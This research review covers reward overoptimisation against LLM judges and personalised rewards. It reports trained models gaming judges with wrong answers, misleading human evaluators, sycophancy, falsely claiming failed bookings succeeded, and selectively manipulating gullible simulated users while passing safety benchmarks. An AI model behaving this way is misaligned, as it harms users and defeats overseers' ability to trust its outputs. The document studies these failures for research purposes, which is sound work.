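Optimisation only chooses among responses to the same prompt. If a judge added ten points to every answer to one question, best-of-n would pick the same winner. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the extra points would cancel when the probabilities for that prompt were rescaled to sum to one. A correlation computed over a whole dataset includes differences between prompts, so a judge can get a high correlation just by recognising which prompts tend to get good answers.

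In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score responses to 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100, with four responses from Llama models per prompt. The scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores supplied with the data, but at only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores, which implies that agreement within prompts contributed only about 0.06 of the 0.47.

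Choosing the judge's favourite of the four responses gave 21% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect choice would have given, a figure Landesberg calls "recovery". He also tested five other judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Correlation over all responses | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
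| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

For every judge, the share of the possible gain recovered is close to the within-prompt correlation, as it would be if scores and quality were jointly normally distributed. As a rough rule, then, a within-prompt correlation of 0.3 would recover about 30% of the possible gain. Landesberg did not train any model against the judges, so this rule covers only a single round of selection.

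GPT-5 did poorly partly because it used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of its comparisons between similar responses were ties. When Landesberg asked it directly which of two responses was better, recovery on those pairs rose from 21% to 61%, but the improvement did not carry over to a stricter test with four responses and a fixed budget. Including one deliberately unhelpful response per prompt raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling the similar responses apart.

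Researchers in machine translation have dealt with this problem for years. *Ties Matter* (2023) describes how an annual competition for automatic quality metrics has switched between correlating scores over all translations and correlating them separately for each source sentence. The 2024 competition included "sentinel" metrics, which *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) uses to check measures of agreement. One sentinel scores a translation from the source text alone, so it gives every translation of a passage the same score. If a measure of agreement ranks this sentinel highly, the ranking reflects something other than the ability to choose between translations.

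The correlation of 0.3 for personalised responses partly avoids this problem, because each rating compares two responses to the same prompt. But it is still calculated across different prompts, users and attributes, so a judge could do fairly well by knowing that personalisation helps more with holiday plans than with dictionary definitions, without knowing which of 16 personalised holiday plans would suit the user. A sentinel judge that sees the prompt and the user's attributes, but neither response, would be an easy check here too. If it also reached 0.3, most of the measured agreement could come from information that can't help a policy choose between responses.

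## What happens to a model trained against an unreliable judge?

A model trained against an unreliable judge often learns to write answers that the judge wrongly accepts. In several 2026 experiments, the judge's approval rose sharply while accuracy stayed level or fell. The clearest evidence comes from grade-school maths, where researchers can check every answer against a known solution. Personalised responses have no known solution, so these results apply to them only by analogy.

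### Small models and frozen judges

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school maths problems. After training on 2,000 worked solutions, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems, respectively. Eight other language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, served as judges and stayed frozen (unchanged) throughout training. Each judge saw a problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and had to say whether the solution's final answer was right. The reward depended on how much more likely the judge was to answer "yes" than "no".

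The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples eight solutions to each problem from the policy and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. Wang used no KL penalty and trained for 150 to 250 steps. He tested 12 pairings of policy and judge, with two to four runs each. As a control, he trained both policies the same way with a reward based on whether the solution was actually correct.

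The table shows eight of the pairings and the two controls at the start and after 150 steps. Acceptance is how often the judge accepted the policy's answers to the held-out problems.

| Source of reward | Policy | Acceptance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
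| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.5B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Correct answers | 0.5B | – | 33% → 32% |
| Correct answers | 1.5B | – | 61% → 65% |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. No pairing's average accuracy rose by more than 4 percentage points, about one standard error with 200 problems. Some single runs gained up to 8.5 points, so the study can't rule out small improvements.

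The controls help show how much of this the judges caused. On a larger set of 500 problems, the reward for correct answers raised the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy by 5.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6). The judges therefore prevented a gain that the same recipe could produce in that policy. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points in the control, which is indistinguishable from zero, so it might not have improved under any reward in so short a run. But its accuracy didn't collapse in the control the way it did under the weakest judges.

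The errors the judges accepted look like ordinary homework mistakes. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, but then wrote that 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, which was the hardest to fool, gave this solution a score of 0.82 out of 1.

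An LLM agent sorted 220 answers that the judge had accepted but the automatic check had marked wrong, according to the first error in each. In 127 of them, the first error was a wrong plan, such as one that left out a step. In 54 it was an arithmetic slip, and in 28 it was a misread quantity. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the wrong answers the judge accepted were shorter on average than those it rejected, so the policies weren't winning approval through length. The accepted answers were also real attempts at the problem, unlike the nearly empty text that LLM judges can sometimes reward.

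### No early peak in accuracy

In the usual overoptimisation curve, which Gao and colleagues measured, true quality rises before it falls. Wang says that his experiments do not show this pattern. The judges accepted between 16% and 56% of the policies' wrong answers before training began, so a policy could raise its reward from the start by writing more answers of that kind. Stopping early would have limited the damage under the weak judges, but it would not have produced a detectable gain in accuracy.

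A developer watching the training run could easily have mistaken an early rise in accuracy for a better ability to solve problems. During training, a policy's answers are random samples, and their accuracy rose early in 11 of the 12 pairings before falling. Wang compared these samples with the policy's "greedy" answers, which it gives by always choosing the most probable next piece of text. After 50 steps against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger policy's random samples were 23 points more accurate than before, but its greedy answers were only 3.5 points more accurate, which could be chance. Training had mostly made the policy less random, so its samples more often matched the answer it already favoured. This helps anyone who uses the policy with random sampling, but it adds little ability to solve new problems. The control runs showed the same early rise.

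### Better judges are harder to fool

Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of right answers at the start, then tracked the share of wrong answers it accepted. He measured how deeply a policy fools its judge by dividing the increase in that share by the largest possible increase. With the smaller policy and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, for example, the share rose from 26.5% to 86%, which gives a value of about 0.8.

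He compared this measure with each judge's AUC before training. AUC is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across the 12 pairings, a higher AUC went with shallower fooling (Spearman correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The interval understates the uncertainty because the pairings share judges and policies.

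Within each model family, larger judges were fooled less. For the smaller policy, the depth of fooling was 0.98 with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 0.82 with the 3-billion one and 0.37 with the 7-billion one. Judges of similar size from different families varied a lot. The depth was 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.85 with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, even though their AUCs at the start of training were almost the same, at 0.84 and 0.83.

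AUC can be converted roughly into a correlation and compared with the 0.3 that Zhang and colleagues found for personalised responses. If half the answers are right, and the judge's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.68 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge had this AUC on the larger policy's answers, and training against that judge cut accuracy from 61% to 43%. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge had an AUC of 0.87 on the same policy's answers, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.6, and training against that judge did not change accuracy.

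These figures show that a judge with a correlation of about 0.3 can seriously damage a model when used as its training reward. They are not forecasts for personalised training, because maths answers are right or wrong, Wang used no KL penalty, and a personalised judge's errors could be easier or harder to exploit.

Wang examines whether the speed of judge hacking depends on the judge itself or on the capability gap between judge and policy. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy reached half of the possible increase against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge after about 26 steps, while the 1.5-billion-parameter policy took about 90 against the 7-billion one. This counts against the gap theory, which predicts that the first policy would take at least as long because its judge had the larger advantage. However, 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally. Only one judge was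 smaller than its policy, and it came from a different model family and solved the problems about as well as the policy did.

Wang also tried to predict how deeply a judge would be fooled, using measurements taken before training. He screened eight candidate measurements and chose one before testing it on three new judges. That measurement ranked two of the three pairs of judges correctly, while AUC ranked all three pairs correctly. Since a random guess would put three judges in the right order one time in six, he considers the test inconclusive.

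The study covers one task, one judge prompt and small models, and the judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first. Wang's automatic check also made mistakes. In a sample of 300 accepted answers that it had marked wrong, 17 were right, 12 of them from a single pairing. Claude Opus 5.5 ran the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction, and he reports that he checked all the figures and numbers himself.

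### A model that judges its own answers

Earlier in 2026, Zhou had found a similar effect in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, in which a model judged its own answers. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each GSM8K problem and judged them without seeing the correct answer. Zhou then used DPO to train it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. The model had to answer without its usual step-by-step reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. Over two rounds of training, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by 3 points and the share accepted hardly changed.

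The new errors also fooled judges not used in the training. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma judge accepted 76% of the wrong answers before the last round of training and 92% after it. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the figure rose from 57% to 77%. A panel that required approval from a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run, and 65% on average over three runs. Wang found less transfer between judges, and the amount varied. Errors that had fooled the smallest Qwen2.5 judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, while errors that had fooled the larger Qwen judges fooled it to some extent.

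Zhou points out that a judge's acceptance rate can exceed true accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, so the possible gap is smaller when the policy is usually right. When the Qwen model reasoned step by step and began with an accuracy of 84%, the gap after training was only 9 points, compared with 74 points in the main experiment. Zhou uses the policy's error rate before training as the practical ceiling, on the grounds that training leaves accuracy roughly unchanged. Wang's results show that the gap can exceed this ceiling. With the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 judge, the policy started with 67% of its answers wrong, but the gap grew to 98 points because accuracy collapsed.

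A model does not always learn to exploit these errors during training. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the judge's approval became inflated in three of five runs. A developer who tried a risky reward once without trouble could still see inflated approval on the next attempt.

The judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the solution, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. Zhou then trained a policy on a stricter version, in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat, so the new reward prevented deception but didn't teach the policy more maths.

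This remedy needs a judge that can solve the problem itself. The Qwen judge could do this 93% of the time, but a weaker judge of computer code became easier to fool when it had to commit to its own solution first. The remedy also needs answers that can be matched exactly, and personalised responses cannot be. The nearest equivalent would be a judge that commits to a list of criteria before reading the response, which Zhou leaves for future work.

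### Good answers that the judge rejects

Judges also reject good answers, and a policy can learn from those errors. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) examines models trained on judges' verdicts about factual questions. On the kinds of question where a strict judge accepted the fewest answers (the lowest third), models trained with that judge refused to answer 7 to 11 percentage points more often than models trained without a judge. They refused less often on other kinds, so the judge changed which questions they refused but not how many. Using several judges would catch only some of these mistakes, because most of the other judges also rejected between 61% and 88% of the right answers that any one judge had rejected.

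### A judge tuned on too few examples

A developer might try to make a judge harder to fool by rewriting its instructions until its scores match human ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an attempt to do this for a judge that scored code quality from 1 to 5. After its instructions were tuned on 15 code directories, the judge gave exactly the same score as human experts on 80% of them. With the same instructions, agreement fell to 51.9% on the full set of 54. If the full set includes the original 15 and the judge did as well on them as before, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%.

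Part of the drop may come from a change in the labels. Senior engineers scored only the original 15 directories, and a language model tuned to imitate them scored the other 39. Low agreement on those 39 could therefore reflect that model's mistakes as well as the judge's. Even so, 80% agreement on the examples used for tuning is poor evidence of agreement on new ones.

Wahi also saw an optimiser exploit a judge without changing a model's parameters. The optimiser was rewriting the instructions for a system that reviews contracts, and it found that the judge favoured certain keywords. The rewritten instructions required the system to put those keywords in a standard opening to every explanation. The share of explanations the judge approved rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system became no better at finding defects in contracts. These results come from single runs on one family of proprietary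 models, and other researchers can't repeat them because the systems are internal to a company.

### Human evaluators

The best-known evidence that training can mislead people as well as automated judges comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues' *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO to answer questions about long stories and write short programs, then paid people to decide whether the answers were correct, allowing three minutes for a question and ten for a program. The share of answers that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the answers were barely more accurate.

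The wrong answers had also become more convincing. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer on problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

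On the story questions, the trained model fabricated more persuasive evidence and contradicted itself less. On programming, it wrote tangled code that passed the few simple tests people tried. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved, and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

The programming reward, which gave credit for passing the two easiest tests, correlated at 0.59 with people's verdicts, while people's verdicts correlated with one another at 0.63. A proxy can therefore agree with people nearly as well as they agree with each other and still teach a policy to mislead them.

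*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a later study, reports a similar result. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with statements that are literally true).

The 2024 results on story questions are much weaker than they first seemed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the story (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026). The policy saw only the beginning of it, and GPT-4o judged that about 87% of these shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The policy could therefore seldom learn to answer correctly, and could gain little reward except by sounding correct.

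Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full story. They also switched to a newer policy model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy could not improve, but the choice of model or prompt must also have affected the original result. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retest the reward model built for the task.

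The programming result has held up better. The training set-up cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues say in a forum version of the critique that they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect. They also accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback.

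Wen and colleagues told their critics that they had limited the information on purpose. Whether or not this was realistic for story questions, a judge that has to rate personalised responses while knowing little about the user is in a similar position.

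## What further goes wrong when the reward is fitted to one person?

A reward fitted to one person is based on far less data than a pooled reward, which limits how much optimisation can achieve. It also gives the policy information about whoever will judge its responses, so the policy can exploit that person's habits and weaknesses. This is much harder when the raters are anonymous annotators.

### What 20 comparisons can support

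Aouad and colleagues proved an upper bound that gives a rough idea of how little optimisation one user's data can justify. Increasing the KL budget beyond log(1 + 2pM) nats does not raise the highest possible gain, where M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of responses that suit a given prompt. Suppose a user has compared 20 pairs of responses, and a tenth of those responses suit any new prompt. The limit is then log 5, or 1.6 nats, which is about the KL divergence of best-of-12 sampling. With 100,000 pooled comparisons and the same p, the limit is 9.9 nats, or about best-of-54,000. The ceiling on the gain in gold reward is 1.8 standard deviations for the single user and 4.5 for the pool.

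In practice the single user would gain less than 1.8. Twenty comparisons cover at most 40 responses, of which about four would suit a given prompt. The best of four random draws is on average only 1.0 standard deviation above the mean, and a reward model could hardly identify it reliably, because the user has compared few of the four with one another. Aouad and colleagues' guarantee that a developer can get close to the ceiling applies only when p√(2M) is at least 4, which requires at least 800 comparisons when p = 0.1.

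These figures are only illustrative, because the bound assumes that a user's choice between two answers reveals nothing about a third, and that the 20 comparisons are the only information about what the user likes. A reward model trained on other people's preferences already captures much of what most users want and how their tastes tend to differ, so the comparisons only need to place the new user among them. P-SOUPS, a synthetic dataset, defines each user by three either-or preferences about expertise, informativeness and style, so three well-chosen comparisons, answered without error, would identify a user's preferences completely.

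Dong and colleagues tested how well this works for simulated new users with 30, 100 or 300 comparisons each. The best method was group preference optimisation, which trains a small extra network on data from many users to predict someone's preferences from a few examples. It was nearly as accurate as separate reward models trained on each user's full data. Copying the reward model of the most similar existing user was barely better than ignoring the user's identity.

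However, the new users were blends of the same eight reward models as the existing ones, so their tastes could not fall far outside the existing range. On P-SOUPS, where users disagree much more, group preference optimisation did not learn personal preferences effectively, and more data did not help. A different method that shares data between users was the most accurate on average, but it only partly captured the preferences of the simulated user who usually disagreed with the majority, while a separate model did capture them. Sharing data therefore seems to work least well for people with unusual tastes, who have the most to gain from personalisation.

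### Mistakes about the user

If a judge relies on an inferred profile, mistakes in the profile become mistakes in the reward. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, human annotators found many such mistakes in profiles drawn from real conversations. Five LLMs given the same instructions caught only 23% to 58% of the attributes the annotators had found problematic. Warning the LLMs about the most common errors raised this above 75% for four of the five, but more than half of the attributes those four then flagged were fine.

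A mistake about one person makes little difference to a pooled reward, but in a personal reward it pushes every relevant response in the same direction. For example, if the profile wrongly says that the user is learning French, the judge may prefer answers that include French words, and a policy trained against the judge would learn to produce them. If the policy reads the same profile, it starts with the same error, and the judge rewards it for acting on that error. Testing on new prompts would expose the problem only if the user rated the responses. Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

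### Rewarding agreement

People sometimes reward a chatbot for agreeing with them when a less agreeable answer would serve them better. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this contributed to the failed GPT-4o update, which the company finished releasing on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed its system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

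OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The changes included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, adjustments to memory, and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, since feedback can favour agreeable responses. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. Its account includes no experiment that separates these causes.

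The user trial before release was a poor check because it relied on much the same signal as the reward. OpenAI's trials compare models by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between responses and usage patterns. A model trained to win approval is likely to do well on these measures.

The thumbs reward could still produce flattery tailored to each person, even though it pooled everyone's feedback. A policy only has to learn to agree with whoever is speaking, because it can get each user's opinions from what they say and from memory.

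*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, by Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), reports a more controlled test. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's AI chatbot would react to a response with a heart emoji. They chose hearts partly because hearts predicted whether people kept using the chatbot. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% higher odds for the same difference in thumbs-up.

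The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, but different weights on the heart reward. The researchers randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on heart reward | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
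|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Only about one message in 1,000 receives a heart, so the 28% increase means roughly 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. This increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 9.7% increase is less certain (p = 0.03), because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though the researchers randomised by user and many users presumably sent several prompts.

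The trained models were more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version with the highest weight also began to end conversations for no reason, sometimes saying goodbye in consecutive turns. Users often give a heart as a conversation closes, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one in the training data. The extra goodbyes probably explain little of the increase in hearts, because if an extra 2.1% of responses have twice the usual chance of a heart, the overall rate rises by only about 2%.

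Before this training, the reward model's average score had correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users, across ten versions of the chatbot not trained directly on hearts. But that correlation compares averages over whole models, so it gives little information about which features of a single response the reward model overvalues. Han and colleagues conclude that they can use the score to screen new models only alongside separate checks on qualities such as helpfulness and safety.

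Whether the trained models were overoptimised depends on which gold reward is used. Real hearts were still rising at the highest weight tested, so the models were not overoptimised by that standard. Helpfulness fell at both weights, although that score comes from another learned reward model, not from users. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the models gained hearts while maintaining helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in helpfulness.

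A reward model fitted to one person's heart reactions would have almost no data. At the average rate, someone who receives 20 replies a day would leave about 20 hearts in nearly three years. A developer would have to rely on reactions pooled across users or ask the user for more feedback.

### Targeting the users who reward bad behaviour

A policy with no information about its raters can learn only tricks that work on average, but one that has information about who will rate it can learn to use a trick only on the people who fall for it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested this with simulated users.

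The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already had safety training. Another language model played users who discussed personal problems as if with a therapist, asked for advice about trying something risky, asked political questions, or wanted to book tickets through a tool that always failed. It also rated the responses from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers labelled the top sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, then trained the Llama model on both groups using Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need paired comparisons.

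At first every simulated user was "gameable", meaning harmful behaviour could win a good rating. Harmful behaviour emerged in all four settings within a few rounds. The policy told a pharmacist with a gambling addiction that taking medicine from work to sell was a reasonable plan. It also claimed that a failed booking had succeeded.

Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users gameable. Their profiles described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other profiles described independent people, who rated sound advice more highly. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage those users' harmful habits and treated almost everyone else appropriately.

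Such a small group can matter because the policy can distinguish its members from other users. Suppose encouraging a gambler gains 3 rating points from a gameable user and loses 3 from anyone else. A policy that couldn't distinguish them would lose 2.9 points on average by encouraging everyone, so training would discourage the behaviour. If the profile identifies the gameable users, the policy can encourage only them, gaining 3 points from each and losing none from other users. The size of the group then affects how many examples the policy has to learn from, but not which behaviour gets the highest ratings.

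The policy can learn to target gameable users even when their profiles don't mention gullibility. In further tests, half of the users were gameable. When the two groups' profiles differed only in favourite colour, the policy learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than it had with descriptions of gullibility. When the profiles were identical, the policy had to infer from the conversation which users were gameable. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others, so the behaviour also affected users who would not have rewarded it.

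Ordinary testing could easily miss this. On standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the policy trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than the original model. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the benchmark scores but hardly reduced the harm in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up three quarters of the data. Having another LLM remove harmful conversations before each round of training often helped, but in the booking setting the policy stopped lying about bookings and started discouraging users from making them. When asked to write out its reasoning first, a trained model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

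Harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The result for 2% of users is narrower, since it comes only from the therapy setting. Williams and colleagues decided in advance that some users would reward harmful advice, so the study cannot estimate how common such users are. They argue that harmful behaviour can emerge even if only a small minority of real people give feedback like this.

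Simulated users may also be easier to please than real ones. Kirk and colleagues found that simulated users were more sycophantic than chatbots, which were in turn more sycophantic than the people they talked to. The simulated users were highly sycophantic from their first reply and became more so, whereas people changed only slightly. These findings concern how users write rather than how they rate responses, and Kirk and colleagues used a different model to play the user. Even so, they give a reason to doubt that real users would teach a policy the same habits as quickly.

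*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) builds on the therapy, advice and political environments. The original advice and political data contained only gameable users, with nothing in the prompt to identify them, so the study had to create contrasting versions to compare the two groups. It reports that safety training can increase or reduce harmful behaviour, depending on the design of the environment. This agrees with the mixed results of the 2024 remedies, but the study extends the 2% experiment rather than repeating it exactly.

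All these experiments used a single policy for all users. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to get worse if each user has a separately trained model, but they did not test this.

### Losing safe behaviour

A person's preferences can also conflict with the rules a developer wants every model to follow. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning, and fine-tuned separate copies on individual users' comparisons. They then tested the copies on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Performance on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20% for users from P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM, even though the models became better at predicting those users' choices. Performance hardly changed for the annotators of Reddit summaries.

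The content of the preferences probably matters, though some of the damage may arise because fine-tuning on any new data makes a model forget some of what it knew. If forgetting were the only cause, the summary data should have done similar damage, since it is the narrowest of the three datasets and falls between the other two in size. The summary annotators also agreed with one another far more than the simulated users did. But both datasets that caused damage are synthetic, and real people might disagree less sharply.

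Dong and colleagues evaluated reward models but did not train a policy, so the 20% does not measure how much more often a personalised chatbot would behave unsafely. A reward model that is worse at recognising safe responses would be a bad training signal, but a KL penalty or a separate safety reward could limit the effect.

Han and colleagues did train policies, and they found a related problem in real users' reactions. Their heart reward sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people seldom react warmly to them. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. Safety scores still fell by similar amounts in both versions trained on hearts.

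### The missing experiment

The most direct way to test personal rewards would be to fit one to each of many users, train policies against it at several optimisation strengths, and ask the same users to rate the results without knowing which policy produced them. Three searches of arXiv found no overoptimisation curve measured this way. The searches did not cover work that appeared only in journals or on company websites, and companies may have unpublished results.

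The closest available studies each lack something essential. Han and colleagues varied the strength of the reward and measured real reactions, but used one reward for everybody. Williams and colleagues followed policies throughout training, but a language model supplied the feedback.

Ma and colleagues used several reward models for best-of-n and PPO, and checked whether the models that were more accurate on their personalised benchmark led to better responses. The Spearman correlation between benchmark accuracy and response quality was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. For two older personalised benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. The reported values are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models, and with so few, even 0.37 could easily be chance. The benchmark's users did not rate the new responses.

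Kirk and colleagues asked real users to each judge a chatbot fine-tuned on that user's earlier ratings. But each person tried only one such chatbot, so the comparison cannot show whether more training would have made it better or worse.

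## Can overoptimisation be predicted or detected in time?

In maths, where every answer is right or wrong, a well-designed benchmark can predict fairly well which reward models will produce good results. No benchmark has yet been shown to do this for personal preferences. Developers can also look for overoptimisation during training, but this requires human ratings, and a single user is unlikely to give enough of them to reveal a modest fall in quality.

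### Benchmark scores and trained policies

The most direct way to evaluate a reward model is to train a policy with it and test the result. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this the gold standard but prohibitively expensive. Most developers instead rely on benchmarks, which measure how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score.

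The evidence that this accuracy matters is mixed. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) reports that better reward models led to better-aligned policies. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance. It also reports that reward models with similar accuracy could differ a lot in how they overoptimised. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that progress in evaluating reward models has not brought matching gains in downstream tasks.

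Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) looked for better benchmark designs in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*. They took 14 publicly available reward models and 500 maths problems, and used a policy to generate 1,024 answers to each problem. They then applied best-of-n with each reward model and fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to two curves, one for the proxy reward and one for the true reward. The true reward was either the strongest reward model's score or the correctness of the answer. Their measure of overoptimisation, γ, is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true-reward curve.

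This "degree of overoptimisation" measures the whole gap between the curves, not just a fall in quality. For the harmless proxy described earlier, whose gold gain is always 0.3 times its proxy gain, γ is 0.7/0.3, or 2.3, even though quality never falls. A second proxy has a proxy curve of d − 0.05d² and a gold curve of d − 0.25d², which peaks at 4 nats and then declines. Its γ is only 0.55 up to 1,024 samples.

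γ was strongly related to how well each reward model worked. For best-of-64 on the same problems, this is true almost by construction, because γ is calculated from the same kind of results. The relationship with PPO is better evidence. There, γ accounted for more than 70% of the variation in the policies' accuracy, although Kim and colleagues could run PPO with only nine or ten of the reward models.

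Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 model calls per reward model, so Kim and colleagues tested which of 16 benchmark designs that need less computation tracked it. The table gives r² (the share of variation accounted for) between benchmark score and γ for two policies, with correctness as the true reward.

| Correct answers | Wrong answers | r², maths policy | r², general policy |
|---|---|---|---|
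| One, by a human | One, by GPT-4 before alignment training | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, by a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One by GPT-4o, in three styles | One by GPT-4o, in three styles | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, by various models | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Three, by various models | Three, by various models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The maths part of RewardBench uses the first design. It does badly partly because the human solutions averaged 219 tokens (word fragments) and GPT-4o's versions averaged 407, so a reward model can separate right from wrong by length or style without assessing the reasoning. The best designs remove such differences and compare several answers from many models, which is closer to how a reward model is used when a policy is optimised against it.

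Kim and colleagues warn against designing a benchmark only to match γ. One design had an r² of almost 0.9 with γ but only 0.74 with PPO results, while another reached 0.83 with PPO. They see this as Goodhart's law applied to benchmarks. With so few reward models, the difference between 0.74 and 0.83 could easily be chance, but their advice is still sensible because γ comes from best-of-n, and other methods can exploit different errors. In a smaller test on safety, their design ranked nine reward models in roughly the right order (Spearman correlation above 0.6), but the r² was not significant.

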